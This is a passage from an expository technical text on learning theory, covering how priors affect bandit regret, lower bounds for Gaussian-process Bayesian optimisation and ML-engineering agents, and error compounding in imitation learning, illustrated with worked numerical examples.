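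A learner can get the information from outside the task instead of incurring regret to acquire it. Shufaro and colleagues tested this with two language models that answered multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned one unit, and each use of the larger model subtracted 0.1. In one setting, the system used the larger model for half of 200 questions. Its regret was 38 when it picked those questions by estimating how much information was available, and 44.5 when it picked them at random. Using the larger model for every question lowered regret to 22, because the deduction for each use was small.

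### What a prior is worth in the long run

The hard priors above change with T, because the gap between the options shrinks as the run gets longer. If the prior stays fixed, regret eventually grows much more slowly. Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved that for a smooth prior the lowest possible Bayesian regret grows as (log T)², which increases only fourfold between 1,000 and 1,000,000 rounds.

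The average regret has two factors of log T. The first comes from Lai and Robbins's result for a single problem, where regret is of order (log T)/Δ for a gap of Δ between the options. This regret grows as the gap shrinks to about 1/√T, below which the learner loses little by picking either option. Averaging 1/Δ over gaps down to that size gives the second factor, also of order log T. Changing the prior affects only the constant in front, which depends on how likely near ties are.

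Lai also found a rule that ignores the prior and still achieves the slowest possible long-run growth in regret, so knowing the prior brings no lasting advantage. Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds*, show that it can help a great deal in the earlier rounds. For normally distributed rewards, a prior with standard deviation σ₀ gives as much information as σ²/σ₀² observations of each option, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

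By this measure, most priors look weak in the earlier comparison of two AI systems. A single run has a standard deviation of about 0.5 when the success rate is near 50%, so a tester who can predict each system's rate to within about five percentage points has as much information as 100 runs of each system would give her. Telling 50% from 52% took at least 6,620 runs of each. To match that, a prior would have to predict each rate to within about 0.6 points, which usually requires a similar amount of earlier data.

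*Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) gives a lower bound on regret for linear rewards that separates an early "burn-in" stage from the long run. The prior strongly affects the burn-in regret but hardly affects the long-run regret, which is of order d√T for d features and T rounds. The burn-in lasts for a number of rounds proportional to the prior variance of the weights divided by the variance of the noise, so a vague prior or precise measurements make it longer.

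Some knowledge does stop regret from growing indefinitely. Regret normally keeps growing with log T, but the doctor who knew that the two cure rates were 50% and 60% lost about 7 cures in total. Usually, a doctor who has settled on B must still test A occasionally, in case A cures 65%. If she knows that the best treatment cures 60%, a long record of 60% for B is enough to show that B is best, without any more trials of A. Bubeck and Liu prove that Thompson sampling's regret stays bounded in this case. Their bound is about 578/Δ, or 5,780 cures for the doctor, which is far above the method's actual regret.

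### Settling for a good enough option

The entropy bound counts all the information the learner would need to identify the single best option. If many options are similar, the learner may need far less information to do well.

Suppose a machine has a dial with a million positions, and moving the dial by 1% of its range changes the reward by at most 0.01. Identifying the best position takes 13.8 nats of information, but identifying the hundredth of the range that contains it takes only 4.6. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) uses this idea from rate-distortion theory, the study of how much information an approximate description requires. Its regret bound includes only the information in an approximate answer that is good enough to act on, plus a small loss per round for the approximation. If the dial were continuous, the exact answer would have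 infinite entropy, but the approximate one would still take 4.6 nats. Halving the tolerance adds only 0.7 nats.

This changes only the analysis, because ordinary Thompson sampling still searches for the best option, which can be a mistake when there are too many. Suppose there are infinitely many options, each with a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one trial reveals an option's reward exactly. Some untried option is always better than the best one so far, so Thompson sampling tries a new option in every round. It earns 0.5 per round on average, which over 1,000 rounds is about 500 units less than the best possible total.

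In satisficing Thompson sampling, the learner looks for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. If it stops at the first reward above 0.95, it needs 20 trials on average and loses about 10 units during the search. It then loses 0.025 units per round, which brings the total loss over 1,000 rounds to about 35 units. The right tolerance depends on how long the learner will use the option it finds, since longer use justifies a longer search.

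### When the prior is wrong

All of these guarantees average over the learner's own prior, so they assume that the prior is right. A small error has a limited effect. Suppose the prior gives every set of possible worlds a probability within η of the correct one, and the learner can lose at most one unit per round. Its true average regret over T rounds is then at most ηT more than the average regret calculated from its own prior. With η = 1%, that adds at most 10 units in 1,000 rounds. Such errors are likely in meta-learning, where a system estimates its prior from earlier tasks. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) considers this application.

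A confident false belief costs more. If the doctor knows the two cure rates and uses Thompson sampling, her total expected loss depends on how likely she thinks it is, at the start, that B is the better treatment. When B really is better, the approximate figures are:

| Initial probability for B | Patients who receive A | Cures lost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 70 | 7 |
| 5% | 195 | 20 |
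| 0.1% | 390 | 39 |

Raising her confidence in a false belief from 95% to 99.9% only doubles the loss, because every patient provides evidence against that belief. She would eventually discover her mistake unless she were completely certain.

The loss can be much higher if acting on a false belief produces no evidence against it. Suppose B is known to cure 60% of patients and a new treatment C cures 70%, but the doctor is 99.9% sure that C cures only 50%. If she uses Thompson sampling, she then gives C to about one patient in 1,000, and she learns nothing about C from the patients who receive B. Over the first 1,000 patients, she loses nearly all of the 100 extra cures that C would have brought.

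Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, prove a lower bound on the number of wrong choices a learner must make when it starts out confident in a wrong option. The bound applies to learners that, like Thompson sampling, never favour an option they consider less likely to be best. In their example, a doctor choosing among eight doses of a cancer drug puts 80% of the probability on a wrong dose and divides the rest equally among the other seven. The best dose succeeds 20 percentage points more often than the others, and she must identify it with at most a 1% chance of error. On some problems of this kind, she must give a wrong dose at least about 30 times. The same formula gives about 20 times for a doctor with no initial preference, so the false belief adds about 10 to the bound.

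### Scientific models and language models as priors

Shufaro and colleagues also simulated dosing of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil, using a prior based on a scientific model. Under standard dosing, only about one in five patients reaches the intended exposure to the drug. For each of 10,000 simulated patients, they used one blood sample and a simple model of how the body clears the drug to recommend one of eight doses. Thompson sampling then adjusted the dose over 11 treatment cycles, using only feedback on whether exposure had been in the target range.

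With this prior, regret was 1.66 successful cycles per patient, compared with 3.07 for Thompson sampling without the prior and 2.97 for standard dosing based on body size. The prior therefore cut Thompson sampling's regret by a factor of 1.85, although the model had supplied only 0.42 of the 2.08 nats needed to identify the best dose. The long-run theory would predict a factor of about 1.12, but eleven cycles are too few for it to apply, and the prior matters most in the early cycles.

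Following the model's first recommendation throughout gave a regret of 1.83, so most of the benefit came from the model and the blood sample. Learning mattered more when the model was wrong. With a badly biased calibration, following the model alone gave a regret of about 3.6, worse than standard dosing, while the combined method's regret rose only to 1.83. With a much more precise blood test, following the model alone gave a lower regret than the combined method, 1.20 against 1.36. These results come from simulated patients who follow known equations, and no trial has tested the method on real patients.

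A language model can supply a prior where no scientific model exists. Lee (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, tested this on a platform for online comics, which has to decide which reader comments to recommend. A new comment has no record of clicks, but a language model can read it. The live experiment compared three versions of Thompson sampling:

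- The first started with a uniform prior, which treats every click rate as equally likely.
- The second used a language model to look for signs that a comment would appeal more to men or to women.
- The third used one to look for references specific to the comic being discussed.

The language-model priors helped most after a comment had received only a small amount of feedback. Their effects varied substantially between demographic groups. The prior based on gender matched readers' clicks best.

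A uniform prior is a weak baseline here. It gives a new comment an expected click rate of 50%, so if real click rates are near 5%, the system will show each new comment too often until enough readers have ignored it. A prior fitted to the click rates of past comments would avoid that mistake without a language model. Part of the gain might therefore come from a more realistic starting point. Comparing the language model's prior with a fitted one would show how much the text contributes.

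The system must also decide how much weight to give the language model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 5% and the system treats this prediction as equivalent to 100 earlier views. After 100 real views, the prediction and the data count equally, and after 9,900 the prediction has 1% of the weight. A heavier weight saves more trials when the prediction is accurate, but the system takes longer to correct the estimate when it is not. Shufaro and colleagues warn that a language-model prior could seem informative on familiar cases and fail on a different population, though they did not test one. Past outcomes can show how accurate a model's predictions have been, but only for cases like those already observed.

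## How many experiments does automated tuning of machine-learning systems need?

Before training a machine-learning model, developers choose many settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model), the batch size and the number of layers. To find out how good a combination is, they have to train a model with it and score the result, which may take minutes or weeks. A program that tunes these settings automatically faces a bandit problem with infinitely many arms. However, similar settings usually give similar scores, so each trial also provides evidence about settings close to the ones it tested. Bayesian optimisation methods express this similarity as a prior and use it to choose each trial.

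### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next trial

The usual prior is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores at any collection of settings as jointly normal. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the scores at settings x and x′, and it usually falls as the settings get farther apart. After each trial, the program computes a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every x. The standard deviation is small near settings the program has tried and large far from them.

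A rule then picks the next trial. GP-UCB, which Srinivas and colleagues introduced in 2010, picks the x with the highest value of

μ(x) + bσ(x),

where a larger b makes the program explore more. This is another form of optimism. Thompson sampling can do the same job.

Suppose a program tunes only the learning rate. Before any trials, it predicts a score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for every learning rate. The first trial scores 0.8, and the noise in a trial has a standard deviation of 0.1. With b = 2 and a common kernel, GP-UCB assigns a value of 0.99 to the tried setting and 2.00 to very distant ones. The highest value, 2.15, is 1.3 length scales from the first trial, where the good result still raises the prediction slightly but the score is still very uncertain. One length scale is the distance at which the covariance has fallen by about half.

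This example uses a Matérn kernel, whose functions become smoother as its parameter ν increases. With ν = 2.5, the functions have two derivatives. As ν goes to infinity, the kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel, whose functions have derivatives of every order.

Most lower bounds for this problem cover every function whose norm is at most some number B, without assuming that the function is random. The norm depends on the kernel and grows when the function takes large values or changes abruptly.

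### One bump among many places

Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved the first lower bounds for noisy trials that hold for every method. Their proof uses functions that are almost flat except for one bump of height 2ε. The program has to find the bump, because every setting outside it falls short of the best by more than ε.

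A narrower bump can hide in more places, but it also has a larger norm. With a Matérn kernel, the norm limit allows a width of order (ε/B)^(1/ν). If there are d settings to tune, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the bump can be in any of about (B/ε)^(d/ν) places. A trial in the wrong place gives almost no information about the others. By the two-world argument, checking one place takes on the order of σ²/ε² trials, where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. The total number of trials T must therefore be at least of order

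(σ²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(d/ν).

For fixed σ and B, this grows as ε^−(2+d/ν). If ν = 2.5, B = 1, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore constants, tuning two settings requires checking about 40 places with 100 trials each, or 4,000 trials in total. Tuning ten settings requires checking 100 million places, or 10 billion trials in total.

For the squared-exponential kernel, bumps can't be nearly as narrow, and their number grows only as a power of log(B/ε). With ten settings and the same error, there are about 2,000 places for a bump instead of 100 million. Scarlett and colleagues' bound is of order (σ²/ε²)(log(B/ε))^(d/2). These bumps never quite reach zero, so the proof must also account for the slight evidence from trials elsewhere.

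If trials have no noise, one trial is enough to check a place. The factor σ²/ε² disappears, and the Matérn bound becomes (B/ε)^(d/ν). Adam Bull had already proved a tight bound for this case in 2011. The table shows how much each minimum grows when the allowed error falls from 1% to 0.5% of B:

| Number of settings | Matérn (ν = 2.5), noisy | Squared exponential, noisy | Matérn (ν = 2.5), noise-free |
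|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 times | 4.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 16 times | 5.7 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 8.1 times | 16 times |

Noise is not the main obstacle when there are many settings and the function is moderately smooth. In the example with ten settings, removing the noise reduces the number of trials by a factor of 100, but the program still needs about 100 million.

Scarlett and colleagues also show that, for Matérn kernels, total regret over T trials is at least of order T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)). With ν = 2.5 and B and σ equal to one, the bound for a million trials is of order 7,200 with two settings and 100,000 with ten. For a bandit with a few arms, worst-case regret over a million trials is of order √T, or 1,000.

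### How close do known methods come?

Upper bounds for these problems depend on the maximum information gain γ_T, the most that T trials could reveal about a function drawn from the Gaussian process. If K is the matrix of covariances between the T trials and λ² is the noise variance, then

γ_T = ½ max log det(I + K/λ²),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the trials. In the learning-rate example, one trial provides 2.31 nats. Repeating it at the same setting adds 0.34 nats, while a trial far away adds another 2.31.

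The information gain is closely related to the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways a function can vary that T trials could detect above the noise. A variation ten times stronger than the noise level counts as 0.91 of a dimension, and one a tenth as strong as the noise level counts as 0.09. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) proves that regret is at least of order √(T·d_T), where d_T is the effective dimension. This bound has the same form as the √(kT) bound for k unrelated arms, and it implies a lower bound of order √(Tγ_T/log T) for every continuous, non-constant kernel.

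The best upper bounds are of order √(Tγ_T), sometimes with an extra factor of √(log T). For Matérn kernels with ν below 2, Ma and Scarlett show that the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor. For ν of 2 or more, the bounds differ by a factor of at most √(log T), which is about 3.7 for a million trials.

For the squared-exponential kernel, the remaining gap was much larger until 2026, of order (log T)^(d/4), or about 700 for ten settings and a million trials. For inputs on the surface of a sphere, *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (Iwazaki, 2026) removed the part of the gap that grows with d. Ma and Scarlett's bound does the same for cumulative regret when each setting varies over its own range, as in tuning.

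GP-UCB itself has a weaker guarantee, of order γ_T√T. With ν = 2.5 and two settings, γ_T is about 52 for a million trials, so the guarantee is about 52,000 units, compared with a lower bound of 7,200. With ten settings, γ_T is about 10,000 and the guarantee is 10 million units, which is uninformative because a million trials can't lose more than two million units when B is one.

The weakness arises because GP-UCB uses earlier scores to choose its next trials. If a good setting gets a low score by chance, GP-UCB may stop trying it and never correct the error. Its confidence intervals must be wide enough to cover such cases. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) compares the widths with and without this problem. For B = 1, 95% confidence and an information gain of 100, the interval must extend about 15 standard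 deviations on each side. If the program had picked its trials without looking at the scores, about 6 would be enough for 4,096 candidate settings.

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, show that for some kernels these intervals cannot be narrowed by more than a constant factor. A proof that covers every kernel therefore cannot improve GP-UCB's guarantee by narrowing them further. It remains open whether narrower intervals would be valid for Matérn or squared-exponential kernels. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) constructs a problem on which two ways of setting b make GP-UCB's regret grow linearly in T, although a better method would have sublinear regret. Other ways of setting b might avoid this.

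Methods with near-optimal guarantees avoid the problem by choosing trials in stages. Within a stage, they test wherever uncertainty is greatest, regardless of the scores so far. At the end of the stage, they discard settings that can no longer be the best. Takeno and colleagues instead split each score in two. If a trial scores 0.80, the program draws a random number, say 0.05, from a distribution with the same variance as the noise, and records 0.85 and 0.75. When the noise is normally distributed, the errors in these two records are independent. The program uses one record to choose trials and the other to judge the settings, so its choices don't bias its judgements. But each record has twice the noise variance of the original score.

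A method with a better guarantee doesn't always perform better. In one simulation, where the program started with rough information about where good settings lay, ordinary GP-UCB did better than the methods that chose trials mainly by uncertainty, even though its guarantee is weaker.

### Why tuning often needs fewer trials

Developers routinely tune systems with ten or more settings without running 10 billion trials. A function that is flat except for one tiny bump is a poor model of most tuning problems. Iwazaki proves in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) that GP-UCB's regret grows only about as fast as √T when the function is instead a smooth enough random draw from the Gaussian process.

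Developers may also settle for less than the optimum. Sixty random combinations have a 95% chance of including one of the best 5%, however many settings there are. Such a combination may be close to the optimum on a broad hill, but it's worthless on the function with the hidden bump, because the bump covers only about a hundred-millionth of the space. Real tuning problems may also have structure that makes them easier than the worst case.

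If only two of ten settings affect the score, and those two are known in advance, the minimum in the example falls from 10 billion trials to 4,000. If they aren't known, the program can search each of the 45 possible pairs, which takes on the order of 180,000 trials.

*Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (Fang and Wang, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that few settings matter. Its program, ExTS, uses a language model to repeatedly refine prompts, code or other candidates, and has about ten settings of its own. On five benchmarks, adjusting one or two of these settings for each task raised average scores by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The important settings differed between tasks. Fang and Wang changed the penalty for failed attempts on one benchmark and the exploration rule on another. The results don't establish that few settings matter, because the gains are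 small compared with the variation between runs and a full search over all the settings might have found larger ones.

**Earlier tasks can reduce the number of experiments needed.** A program can start from a function fitted to earlier tasks and learn only how the new task differs. If the norm of the difference is a tenth of the original norm, the Matérn bound falls by a factor of 10^(d/ν), which is about 6 for two settings and 10,000 for ten. The old tasks must resemble the new one for this to work, because a confident but wrong prior can delay learning, as it did for the doctor.

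Fang and Wang also ran ExTS with the same settings on all five benchmarks and compared it with methods designed for each task. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, it reached 64.9% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the best competing method they ran. On HoVeR, a fact-checking benchmark, the two scored about the same, at 50.5% and 50.3%. Settings can therefore carry over between different tasks, although the comparison would overstate how well they do if the settings had been chosen using the same benchmarks.

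**Partial runs predict full ones.** Suppose a full training run takes 81 hours and there are 81 combinations of settings to try. Training them all takes 6,561 hours. A version of successive halving that keeps the best third at each stage trains all 81 for one hour, the best 27 for three hours, the best nine for nine hours, the best three for 27 hours and the last one for the full 81. This takes only 405 hours, even if training restarts from the beginning at each stage.

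Any of the four cuts can eliminate the best combination. One with a low learning rate, for example, may look poor after one hour but perform best after 81 hours. If the best combination has a 90% chance of surviving each cut, independently of the others, it has a 66% chance of surviving all four.

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) found similar changes in ranking when they compared programs that build machine-learning models by themselves. Most of the improvement over 24 hours came in the first five to ten hours. A strategy of making separate attempts and keeping the best started strongly but slowed down. Another system trailed the rest for most of the run and caught up in the last four hours, so stopping the comparison early would have underrated it. Early scores may be more reliable for single training runs than for these searches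 by AI agents.

### When AI agents run the search

In these programs, called machine-learning engineering agents, a language model writes the training code, runs it, reads the score and chooses what to try next. It can change the whole method as well as numerical settings, so its search space has no fixed number of dimensions and the bounds above do not directly apply.

Fang and Wang point out that such searches are usually limited to tens or hundreds of trials, far too few for the standard guarantees to be useful. A common rule adds an exploration bonus of √(2 log n/m) to an option's average score, where n is the number of trials so far and m is the number given to that option. With scores between 0 and 1, an option that has had 20 of 128 trials gets a bonus of 0.70. A bonus that large can easily outweigh real differences in quality, so the program keeps spreading its trials across options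 instead of refining the best ones.

ExTS creates new branches mainly from candidates that already score well. It solved 19.1% of difficult programming problems, while a standard search with the same budget of 128 solved 18.1%. Each figure is an average of three runs, so the advantage is uncertain.

Brilliantov and colleagues tested how much the search rule matters when the language model is strong. They used tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from public data-science competitions, and gave each search 24 hours on one graphics processor. An agent worked in sessions of up to six hours, and they compared four rules for choosing which earlier solution, if any, the next session would build on. One rule always continued from the latest solution, one continued from the best so far, and one used an exploration bonus. The fourth, Best-of-N, started afresh every time. The agent's percentile was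 the share of human competitors it beat, and no rule did significantly better than another. The largest difference was 2.7 percentile points (95% interval −1.4 to 6.6).

How the agents picked their final solution made a clearer difference. An agent doesn't see the hidden test scores, so it submits the solution with the best score on its own validation data. Under Best-of-N, the submitted solution was on average 6.8 percentile points below the best one the agent had produced. Brilliantov and colleagues attribute part of this gap to unavoidable noise, citing earlier work by Hambardzumyan and colleagues rather than measuring the noise themselves.

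Noise could produce such a gap. Suppose an agent has ten solutions whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of five points, and the errors in its validation scores have the same standard deviation. On average, the best solution is 7.7 points above the mean, but the one with the highest validation score is only 5.4 points above it. Four times as much validation data would halve the error and raise the 5.4 to 6.9. Reusing the same validation data for many attempts can make the scores misleading in other ways, as the random-answer test set showed earlier.

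Part of the measured gap may not be a real loss. Brilliantov and colleagues identify the best solution by its hidden test score, which partly reflects luck. If ten solutions were equally good and each test score had an error of two points, the highest score would still be about three points above the average, and no agent could have predicted which solution would get it.

The gap was smaller, at 1.9 points, when one agent worked for the whole 24 hours in a single session, presumably because the agent kept using the same validation procedure, which made its scores easier to compare. This agent also won medals significantly more often than any of the four search rules.

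More searching helped little unless the agent could also recognise the better solutions. On a subset of 14 tasks, the best solution from one long session was at the 69.3rd percentile, and the submitted one was at the 66.5th. Running three separate sessions in parallel raised the best to 71.8 but the submitted one only to 67.8, and neither gain was statistically clear. When the three sessions could message each other, the best solution was at 68.6, but the submitted one fell to 58.9.

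## Can a learner avoid exploration by copying human experts?

A demonstration can replace a great deal of exploration. Without one, a learner needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts to have an even chance of opening the blank 20-digit lock, but a learner that watches someone open it once knows the whole code. Imitation learning means learning from such demonstrations without seeing rewards. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised training on recorded demonstrations to predict the expert's action in each state, without further interaction.

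### When the learner leaves the expert's path

Supervised learning normally assumes that a system will face the same kind of inputs in use as in training. A policy trained to copy an expert breaks this assumption because its own actions determine what it sees next. Suppose a learner is trained on recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the learner makes a mistake and drifts towards the edge of the road, its next action is more likely to be wrong too, because the recordings contain no examples of driving there.

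Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let ε be the chance per step that the learner picks a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. Each of the H steps in an episode pays at most one unit of reward. In the worst case, the learner earns nothing from its first mistake onwards. The bound then follows in three steps:

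1. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the learner has made no mistake by the end of step t with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ.
2. It therefore loses an expected 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ units at step t, which is at most εt.
3. Adding this up over the episode gives a total loss of at most εH(H + 1)/2, which is of order εH².

With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the exact loss is 37 units out of 100. With a 0.1% error rate, it is 4.9 units over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200. The loss is larger if the mistakes come early. If a learner with an average error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps made all its mistakes at the first step, it would be wrong there 10% of the time and lose 10 units on average, which is exactly εH².

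Errors can also build up when mistakes are reversible. Suppose a light alternates between on and off, and a program predicts each state from its own previous prediction. A slip makes every later prediction wrong until a second slip reverses it. If the program slips 1% of the time, it makes about 29 wrong predictions in 100 steps, compared with one if it were given the true previous state. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the formula behind this figure and credits the example to Kääriäinen.

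### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

Their remedy is to train the learner on the states it reaches itself. The method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains again.
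4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, the developer keeps the version that does best on validation data.

The driver's recordings now include cars near the edge of the road, with the steering that brings them back.

To see how much this helps, imagine that the learner controls the first part of an episode and the expert takes over for the rest. Handing over one step later changes a single action, in a state that the learner itself reached. The learner picks the wrong action there with probability ε, now measured in its own states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. Each delay of the handover adds at most uε to the expected loss, and it takes H delays to give the learner the whole episode, so the total loss is at most

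uεH.

If the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of one unit, a learner with a 1% error rate loses at most one unit over 100 steps, instead of 37. If the loss per mistake is five units, the bound is five. If some mistakes are permanent, the loss per mistake, u, can be as large as the number of steps, H, and the bound is no better than before.

The error rate may also be higher than in ordinary behaviour cloning, because the learner must handle a wider range of states. DAgger's guarantee uses the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected during training. With limited data, the guarantee also requires on the order of u²H² log(1/δ) rounds, which is about 750,000 for u = 5, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, ignoring constants. Ross and colleagues expect a sharper analysis to lower this requirement. They tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed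 earlier approaches.

DAgger requires interaction. The learner has to act in the world before it is competent, and an expert has to be available to label what it does.

### How many demonstrations are necessary?

The εH² bound takes the error rate as given. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, ask how low any learner can bring its loss with N demonstrations. In an MDP with S states, they prove that the loss is at least of order

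SH²/N

on some problem, unless this exceeds the maximum possible loss of H. Behaviour cloning achieves the same order when the expert always takes the same action in the same state at the same step, so in the worst case no cleverer use of the demonstrations would help much. For an expert that acts randomly, copying the observed frequencies of its actions adds only a factor of log N.

The hard problem combines rare states with a permanent penalty. Suppose there are 100 rare states, each with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing at any step, and one common state. The right action in each state is different at every step. It leads to a new random state, while any other action ends all further reward. After 9,999 demonstrations, there is a 37% chance that a given rare state has never appeared at a given step. A learner that reaches such a state has to guess, and with ten actions it is wrong nine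 times in ten. Its error rate is therefore about 0.33% per step, and it loses about 15 units of reward in 100 steps.

Questioning the expert during N episodes does not improve this bound. A learner that departs from the expert's advice ends up in the state without reward, where it can learn nothing more about the task in that episode. It learns most by following the expert throughout, which gives it the same data as N recordings. DAgger has no advantage here because it helps only when the learner can recover from its mistakes.

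Knowing the dynamics helps more, because a learner that knows where every action leads can plan a way back even from states the expert never showed. Rajaraman and colleagues' method splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate where the expert goes in episodes that pass through other states, then chooses its actions in those other states so that its own episodes would match. For a deterministic expert, the loss is at most of order SH^(3/2)/N. With 100 states, 100 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, this bound is one unit instead of ten, ignoring constants.

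*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) proves a lower bound of order H^(3/2)/N for three or more states, so no method can achieve a smaller power of H in general. The matching calculation can be too slow to do exactly, but Rajaraman and colleagues show that an approximate solution is enough. The learner also needs an accurate model of the dynamics, and errors in that model add up over an episode, as they do with the flawed simulators described earlier.

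### When longer tasks need no extra demonstrations

A later result by Foster, Block and Misra (2024) seems to contradict the H² lower bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes the result as showing that a longer task may not harm imitation when the learner trains with log-loss, the usual training objective for language models.

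A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the expert follows one of a million known policies, none of which involves chance. A learner that minimises log-loss on the recorded actions picks a policy that agrees with every demonstration. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of episodes agrees with N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Allowing for all |Π| candidate policies, the learner can be confident, with error probability δ, that its own policy departs from the expert in at most a fraction

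p = log(|Π|/δ)/N

of episodes. With 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, p is 1.7%. The learner can lose at most H units in such an episode, so its expected loss is at most pH, or 1.7 units in a task of 100 steps and 17 in a task of 1,000. The share of the reward at risk stays the same.

The argument is based on the number of bad episodes rather than bad steps. A learner that is wrong throughout 1.7% of episodes also has a per-step error rate of 1.7%. For episodes of 100 steps, εH² then gives a bound of 170 units, which is more than the total reward. The bound is this large because it allows for mistakes spread across many episodes, each of which then goes wrong.

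The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how many policies the learner has to consider. In Rajaraman and colleagues' problem, the expert's action in one state at one step gives no information about any other state or step. With A actions there are A^(SH) possible policies, a number whose logarithm is SH log A, so the loss pH is again of order SH²/N, apart from the factor log A. If the expert instead follows the same rule at every step, the logarithm falls to S log A and the loss grows only in proportion to H. With 100 steps, the learner then needs one hundredth as many demonstrations for the same loss.

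A network that uses the same weights at every step can exploit this, provided it can represent the expert's policy and the expert's rule does not become more complicated as the task gets longer. The learner must also be able to match the expert's actions exactly, which is a reasonable assumption when the actions are words or chess moves.

### Continuous actions

A robot chooses forces and angles, and it will almost never match the expert's numbers exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most one. From n exact samples, a learner can predict the function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of getting the value exactly right at a new point is zero. Guarantees that count mismatched actions therefore give no useful bound, however close the predictions are. Rounding the actions to a fixed list makes exact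 matches possible but introduces errors that may grow.

These small errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that would normally settle down after a disturbance. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the effect of any disturbance fades quickly, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. They consider learners whose policies are smooth, respond only to the current state, and add at most random noise that is the same in every state. If εₙ is the size of error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own states after n demonstrations, the loss in use on some problem in the family is at least of order

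1.05^H · εₙ,

up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The bound covers every training method that uses only the demonstrations, including methods that know the reward.

The proof uses two worlds that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. As a simplified example, take a machine whose deviation x from its target halves at each step if left alone. A control signal changes the next deviation, but the direction depends on the wiring, which the learner cannot see:

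- In world A, the next deviation is 0.5x + u, and the expert uses the signal u = −0.9x.
- In world B, the next deviation is 0.5x − u, and the expert uses u = 0.9x.

Each expert, in its own world, turns a deviation x into −0.4x at each step, so disturbances die out. A learner that copies expert A in world B turns x into 1.4x, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.84 in 20 steps. If the recorded machine never leaves its target, the demonstrations are the same in both worlds.

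A learner could avoid failure in this small example by sending no signal. The full proof uses a richer system in which sending no signal would not match the demonstrations, so any policy that imitates them well fails in at least one of the two worlds. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices in robotics prevent the exponential growth, each under its own conditions.

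With **action chunking**, the learner plans several actions at once and carries them out before looking at the state again. This helps if the system is stable without control, because the deviation can shrink on its own before the learner reacts to it again. In the example, suppose the learner in world B wrongly follows expert A but plans four steps at a time, based on how the deviation would shrink in world A. An initial deviation of 1 becomes 1.4, 0.34, 0.31 and then 0.10. If the learner instead looked at the state and made a new wrong correction at every step, the deviation would reach 3.8 after four steps.

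In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, ordinary behaviour cloning suffered large compounding errors on a hard but stable system. A diffusion policy, which can represent more complicated distributions of actions, did better, and planning four or eight actions at a time reduced the errors further. Even so, sending the system no signal eventually gave smaller errors than any learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control, the error of any learner that has only ordinary expert recordings grows exponentially in the worst case, so avoiding this growth requires different data. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to some of the expert's actions during the task, but record the actions it intended. In the machine example, a single push away from the target would show which way the expert corrects. Their guarantee requires smooth dynamics and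 an expert that can recover from such pushes.

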